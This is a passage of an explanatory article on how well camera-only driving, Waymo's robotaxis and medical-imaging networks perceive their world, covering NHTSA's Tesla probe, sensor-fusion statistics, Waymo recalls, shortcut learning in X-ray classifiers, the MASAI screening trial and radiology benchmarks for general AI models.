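A monitor can check the image for signs of trouble, such as many pixels at their maximum value or a loss of contrast and sharp edges. It can also check whether the system still detects things that should be visible. If the system normally detects lane markings 80 metres ahead and now loses them at 30, the view has probably worsened. Another warning sign is a vehicle that vanishes from the middle of the lane without driving away. Engineers can also train a network on labelled pictures of fog, glare and dust. Tesla seems to do something similar, since NHTSA asked for the training data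 and error counts of two Tesla components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for one minute in every 1,000, and a monitor detects 99% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it, and a company might be tempted to make the warning less intrusive. NHTSA has not published Tesla's reasons for removing the chime, but it has asked what the company did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause.

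On the day it sent the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A warning also has to come early enough. If a car travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a, it needs this distance to stop:

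distance = vt + v²/2a

If fog limits detection to 50 metres and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, software that reacts in half a second can stop in time from about 83 kilometres an hour. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can stop in time from about 65. A system that recognises fog should therefore slow down, whether or not it also alerts the driver. 试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed in bad weather. This would help only when the car recognises poor visibility, which FSD failed to do in time in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

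### Do human eyes show that cameras are enough?

Tesla (2025) described its approach to investors as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". The usual argument for it is that people drive with their eyes and brains, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and a neural network.

Besides seeing the road, drivers hear sirens and feel the car slide. On the 2025 call, Tesla executives said that the cars in its driverless taxi service would use microphones to detect emergency vehicles. But deaf people drive too, so vision probably provides most of what a driver needs.

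The argument that human eyesight is good enough is weaker in glare or fog. In Arizona, low sun contributed to a collision between other vehicles and then blinded the driver who was supposed to supervise FSD. A camera system that matched people exactly would have the same crashes in the same conditions. Under this argument, human performance is the target, although a machine can carry sensors that people lack.

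Whether cameras match eyes depends on the camera and the situation. A good camera can equal the eye in dynamic range and adapt faster, but it cannot move out of the sun's glare as a driver can by leaning. Cameras have also improved since Tesla began selling FSD, so the comparison may differ between its older and newer cars.

The largest unknown is how much the brain helps people see in these conditions. The best networks now beat people at naming objects in artificially distorted photographs, but driving in fog is a very different task. Human drivers also know when they cannot see, and many of them slow down. The nine crashes suggest that FSD did not always detect when its cameras could not see well enough.

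Human driving is good evidence that a vision-only system can work in most conditions. It does not show that a particular set of cameras and software already does, or that adding other sensors would not help.

### What radar and lidar add

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. Automotive radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog and most dust with little loss. Sunlight hardly affects them. Radar also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo.

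Radar is poor at resolving fine detail. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a wavelength of about 4 millimetres and a 10-centimetre antenna, this is 0.04, which makes the beam 4 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres, or about the width of a traffic lane. Such a radar may be unable to tell a stopped car from a sign or bridge above the road. Many older systems therefore ignored stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges, but this meant they missed some stopped cars. Newer imaging radars use many antennas to get a much sharper picture.

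Lidar measures shapes and distances precisely by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres out and 60 back. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in darkness. Direct sun adds noise but usually affects lidar less than it affects a camera. Fog and thick dust scatter lidar's light because its wavelength is much shorter than the droplets are wide. For the conditions in NHTSA's investigation, lidar would therefore help most with glare, and radar with fog and dust.

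Musk has given two main reasons for doing without lidar and radar. One is cost. On the 2025 call, he estimated that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, which uses both. The other is that sensors can disagree. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise". If radar detects an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road, the car has to choose between the two readings, and it may brake hard for a bridge.

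Sensor fusion, the combination of readings from different sensors, is meant to solve this. If the software correctly estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions, adding a second sensor should not make its results worse, because it can give a poor reading little weight. Results can get worse when the software gets that reliability wrong or matches a radar echo to the wrong object. Musk's objection may have been right about the coarse radar and fusion software that Tesla had in 2021, but it does not apply to radar in general. He conceded in the same messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it is now widely available.

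Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that its cameras missed. That is possible, but the document's contents are not public.

### How much a second sensor helps

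Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But some misses may have a shared cause, such as heavy spray that covers both sensors. If p is each sensor's miss rate and β is the share of its misses that come from a shared cause, then

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

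If β is 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. Shared causes then account for almost all the joint misses, even though they cause only 5% of each sensor's misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

At 5%, the pair still misses about 20 times less often than either sensor alone, but 50 times more often than simple multiplication would give. Halving the shared causes would nearly halve the joint miss rate, because unrelated misses contribute very little to it.

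These figures assume that the car responds when either sensor detects something, so it also responds to the false alarms of both. If each sensor falsely reports an object once every 10,000 kilometres, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 5,000. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the car would then miss almost two objects in 1,000, about twice as many as with one sensor. Either rule for handling conflicts between sensors therefore increases one type of error. Extra sensors also don't help if the software misuses their data. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and still failed to predict the pedestrian's path.

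FSD has a second observer in its driver, who may be distracted and can be blinded by the same glare. Suppose the cameras miss one object in 10,000 in normal light and one in 10 in glare, and that one object in 100 appears in glare. Overall, they miss about one object in 1,000. If an attentive driver has the same miss rates, and the two fail independently within each condition, both will miss about 100 objects in a million, nearly all of them in glare. If the cameras were instead paired with a radar that misses one object in 1,000 in any light, both would miss about one in a million.

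## Waymo's driverless fleet: fewer injuries and unfamiliar mistakes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that combine cameras with radar and lidar. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November 2026, California barred the taxis from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

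### The injury record

Waymo counts every crash in which anyone was injured, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the published figures imply about 3 instead of 58.

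The table shows injury crashes per million miles in each area.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |

The human rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does, so the overall reduction depends heavily on where the cars drive. The reduction is about 68% in Phoenix and Los Angeles combined, which account for 59% of the miles. San Francisco, where the human rate is highest, raises the overall figure.

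The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, both from the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are on this measure.

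Another adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and the rate of these was also 82% lower. Airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers, so the airbag figure also weakens the objection that Waymo's cars injure fewer people because they often drive empty.

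The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober and attentive driver. The age of the cars seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison cannot be adjusted for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

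Chance cannot explain the difference. If the human rate is exact, the 182 crashes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79 to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes. The interval for the reduction in serious crashes is wider, about 85 to 99%, because there were only three. Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But it takes its crash data from reports that NHTSA requires, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

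The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, but its rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'. Waymo reports much better results for Austin, but its figures cover later years and count only crashes with injuries. The institute's data probably included few miles in Austin, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

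The outside study supports the direction of Waymo's result but suggests a smaller effect, though it measured a different and mostly milder kind of crash. Neither analysis covers the roads where Waymo had problems in 2026, because the injury comparison includes only surface streets.

### Closed freeway lanes

A driverless car may enter a closed lane because it doesn't detect the signs and cones, or because it detects them but doesn't identify the lane as closed. It may also identify the closure but enter anyway because its software gives something else more weight.

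Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 and entered planned construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect, Waymo stated that the cars did not recognise the signs. It did not specify whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them but could not interpret them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a fault in perception or understanding and the second a bad decision, but Waymo's explanation does not establish which occurred, or whether both did.

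One possible explanation, which the form does not confirm, is that the software treats each cone as a separate obstacle and takes a gap wide enough for a car as a way through, whereas a driver sees the row as a barrier. This would resemble the laboratory finding that many networks respond to an object's parts but not to their arrangement.

Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and slowed the cars when they might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

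The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, with eight more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three more followed on 9 November, when cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

A day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a police traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this manoeuvre patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It probably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to go around them, but did not recognise the manoeuvre. This is an inference, because press accounts describe only the car's movements.

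California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said Waymo's cars had kept entering zones where people were working, despite the measures taken after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

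The new freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. By 30 November Waymo had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

These recalls list at least 24 entries into closed lanes in about seven months. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but without a human rate and Waymo's freeway mileage, nobody can say which does so more often. The regulator's case does not depend on that comparison, because the same kind of failure happened eleven more times after Waymo announced a remedy in June.

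### School buses, floods and hand signals

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would stop or slow for such a bus and then drive on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software rule against blocking priority vehicles, which included buses. When the software determined that the car might be in the bus's way, it moved the car on.

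The car had therefore detected the bus, but it mispredicted what the bus would do, and its rule about blocking then overrode the requirement to wait. The rule was old and had caused no trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo knew of twelve citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

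The update may not have been enough. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software, though Waymo believed its cars now handled stopped buses better than people do (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The explanation in the recall report may be right for the first cases but incomplete for the later ones.

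Water on the road caused a different kind of failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The report doesn't make clear whether the software underestimated the depth or estimated it correctly but rated stopping as more dangerous.

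The other recall of November 2026 concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car might obey an officer's signal to stop but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer, and something then briefly blocked its view of them. If the car moved because it lost sight of the officer, the fault was more in its memory than in its vision. A human driver knows that an order to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it.

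In a more serious case, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Until they publish the car's data, it is unclear whether the car detected the child late, misjudged the child's path or had no time to stop.

Better recognition alone would probably not have prevented the failures in the bus and flood cases. But even there, seeing and choosing are hard to separate. The system might have made a better choice under the same rules if it had more certain estimates of what the bus would do or how deep the water was.

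### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough to give a statistically significant result. A short calculation shows why. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which an event-free record would have only a 5% chance:

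e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

The recent US average for human drivers is close to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. Waymo's total mileage in June 2026 was just short of that.

Even one death raises the distance considerably, whoever caused it.

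| Deaths observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to match the human rate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/N | 275 |
| 1 | 4.74/N | 435 |
| 2 | 6.30/N | 578 |
| 3 | 7.75/N | 711 |

The test is also hard to pass, and a fleet much safer than human drivers could fail to prove it over this distance. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would still average 0.6 deaths per 275 million miles, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one.

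The national average is only a rough comparison. It covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets, and it counts people killed, while Waymo's figures count its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they show sooner whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence that the cars are safer. It would be surprising if they had a higher death rate, but it is possible. A system could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills several people at once, for instance by sending a car into a road crew at speed.

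The calculation also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software. Five cars entered closed lanes on one day in April, and seven did on one day in May. When failures cluster, a long period without any is weaker evidence about the next period than the calculation implies.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. The company defends this by pointing out that studies of automatic braking often pool systems from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too little for statistical analysis. The combined total shows how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but it is less informative about the version on the road today. For example, the fault behind the school bus recall did not exist before August 2025, so miles driven before then could not have revealed it.

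A stricter approach would count only the miles driven by the current release. The fleet's total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271 million in June, an increase of about 4 million a week. A release that stayed in use for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, about 16, so six weeks is long enough to confirm a large reduction in injuries. If no one died in those six weeks, the upper limit on the death rate would still be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

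Most of the system's behaviour carries over from one version to the next, so evidence from earlier mileage shouldn't be discarded entirely after each update. Determining how much carries over requires engineering analysis as well as mileage data. Waymo tests each release before deploying it, and uses those tests and its safety case to argue that the release is safe enough. Crash data later provide a check on that process.

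Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but its comparison with human drivers covers only five. None of the five gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow. Small samples can also make the cars look safer than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. By chance, they would have none about 15% of the time.

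### Safer without seeing like a person

On city streets, Waymo's cars have injured people much less often than human drivers do, but they have also made mistakes that few drivers would make. A system can therefore be safer than people, at least on average and on the roads where it has been tried, without understanding a scene as they do. The crash data do not measure how the cars' perception works, and nobody has published an error consistency score for the fleet. The evidence that the cars see differently from people comes from individual incidents, most of which involved judgement as well as sight.

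The types of crash Waymo's cars avoid suggest why they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 15 for Waymo. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction are among the leading causes of fatal crashes in the United States, and excellent vision doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone. A machine that monitors every direction and keeps to the speed limit can avoid many of these crashes even if it understands what it sees much less well than a person does. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

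An average also does not show who bears the risk. Road workers, police officers and children getting off buses are the most exposed to these unfamiliar mistakes, and fewer collisions at intersections do not offset their risk. California's order reflects this distinction by taking the cars off freeways and leaving them on city streets, which the injury record covers.

Waymo's safety record also reflects the detailed maps its cars follow and the help they get from people. In difficult situations, a car can contact a human agent, who gives the software extra information about the car's surroundings. Waymo says an independent audit found that this remote assistance follows industry practice, but the published crash rates cannot show how the cars would do without it.

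Maps help most with hazards known in advance. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a current map could have kept the cars away from them. After the flood in April, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to exclude roads with a higher risk of deep water. This narrowed the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, without improving the car's ability to assess water. Excluding roads is a sensible way to reduce risk quickly, but it depends on predicting where the hazard will be, so it can't cover a traffic break that began two minutes ago.

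Remote assistance could help there if the car requests it in time. At 65 mph the car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down before a person can study the scene and reply. The June update was a reasonable response, because it made cars slow when they detected a possible construction zone and gave remote staff more ways to help. But it still depended on that detection. If a car mistook the gap between two cones for open road, nothing would trigger a request for help.

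## Reading medical images

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, usually have minutes rather than seconds to study an image, and they can compare it with older ones or ask a colleague. Neural networks have had mixed results at this task. Some early ones that seemed to detect lung disease were largely recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. But in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists who used a network found more cancers with a much smaller reading workload. General multimodal models, which are now available to anyone with a scan, have improved fast on difficult cases but still give many wrong diagnoses with full confidence.

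### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

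A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone. It did better on the mixture because the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

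Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH about 80% of those without. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). Sorting by hospital gets all these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of them right. Sorting by hospital therefore gets about 86% of all pairs right without using any information about the lungs.

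Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, because its style varied between hospitals. Most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanning or image compression.

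The best evidence that networks exploited this comes from an experiment with artificial training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

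### Finding the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Many of the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 had an even worse problem. Their developers took all the X-rays with COVID-19 from one collection and all those without it from another, so any difference between the collections was a shortcut feature. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

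To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected each decision. Some were in the lungs, but others were in left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers.

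Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand. This multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

Simpler networks did no better at new hospitals. Joseph Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while better data had a very sizable one (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). However, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data is not always better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

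Testing a network at another hospital exposes many shortcuts, but not those that work at every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

### Newer networks at outside hospitals

DAMO RADAR, published in *Science* in September 2026, lost much less accuracy at new hospitals than those networks from 2018 and 2020. Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Zhejiang, China, built it to look for 146 kinds of abnormality in abdominal CT scans. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), its average AUC was 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, a drop of about 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the pneumonia network. The comparison is rough because each outside centre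 covered only 68 to 136 of the abnormalities.

One of RADAR's developers said that networks given the whole abdomen easily took shortcuts and missed the important abnormalities. The team therefore followed radiologists' organ-by-organ approach and trained RADAR to match each organ with the part of the written report that described it. In a reading test, RADAR was more accurate than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. The outside tests used old scans, so they show that RADAR can classify images well but don't show whether patients do better when doctors use it.

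### The Swedish screening trial

The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a network in use. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to Lund University, the network in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading. The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

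| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 340 | About 260 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly after screening. The trial tested whether AI raised their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20.

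ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reproduces a release that presents the result as a 12% reduction. But the confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the whole difference. The evidence on aggressive cancers is also weak. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types and the other group had 59, but Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

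The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but how much it helps women is unclear. Screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, yet only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused problems, and treating those women harms them without any benefit.

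The gain did not come with more false alarms, as about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false positive in both groups. The radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If that figure counts each reading separately, about 88% of the mammograms had only one reader.

When these results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. England began a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years in November 2026 (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

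The network in MASAI had a much narrower task than general vision because it only had to rate the risk of cancer in mammograms. A mammogram always shows a breast, from a few standard angles, so the images vary far less than street scenes do. The trial's design also limited the harm from wrong ratings. If the network rated a healthy breast as high risk, a second radiologist spent a little time on it, and if it rated a cancer as low risk, one radiologist still had a chance to find it.

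### Why most alarms in screening are false

When a disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms, even if the test is accurate. Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 50 of them have cancer. A test with 90% sensitivity finds 45 of the 50. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,950 people without cancer, or about 498. Only 45 of the 543 people with a positive result, about 8%, have cancer.

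With prevalence p, the share of people who have the disease, the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same test does much better in a clinic where doctors have referred people with symptoms.

| People with cancer per 10,000 | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8 |
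| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82 |

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The test is right for 95% of the people screened, but a doctor who called everyone healthy would be right for 99.5% and find no cancers. Raising the test's specificity to 98.5%, as in the MASAI trial, would cut the false alarms from 498 to 149.

A negative result is much more reliable. It is wrong for only about one person in 1,900, which is partly why a single reader may be enough for most mammograms.

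The pneumonia network had the same problem in Indiana, where 1% of the X-rays showed the disease. At a setting meant to catch at least 95% of cases, it flagged 38 of the 39 X-rays with pneumonia and about 2,900 of the 3,768 without it.

### General models on difficult scans

Multimodal models have been trained on few hospital scans. Public training data mostly leave out CT and MRI images because they often include recognisable faces, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026). The article describes a hospital-trained model that read brain scans better than GPT-5.

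In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested general models on 50 difficult cases. Each case was an image with no patient history, and the task was to give the single most specific diagnosis. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In one case GPT-5 missed an obvious abnormality near the bladder and reported cysts in kidneys that were normal. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 took six times as long as at low effort, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

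The cases were deliberately hard, so these scores don't apply to routine work. In a study from the same summer, the best model did about as well as expert radiologists on exam-style cases from the Radiological Society of North America (Morton, *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*).

Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its website and 57% through its programming interface, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Despite the title, the model may not have surpassed the trainees. The original paper's separate scores for X-rays, CT and MRI imply that the trainees averaged about 56%, not 45%.

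A second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating with each answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. A correct answer earns more points the higher its confidence rating, a wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 989 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with the radiologists.

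A simplified example shows how these two results fit together. Suppose two models each diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly, and a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the first model answers every case, it scores 60 − 40 = 20. If the second says "I don't know" on 30 of the 40 cases it would otherwise get wrong, it scores 60 − 10 = 50. The second model is also much more useful to a hospital, because a radiologist knows which cases to take over.

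The leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than this test, so they may already have closed the accuracy gap. Higher accuracy would not by itself show that they are better at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

### How wrong suggestions affect the reader

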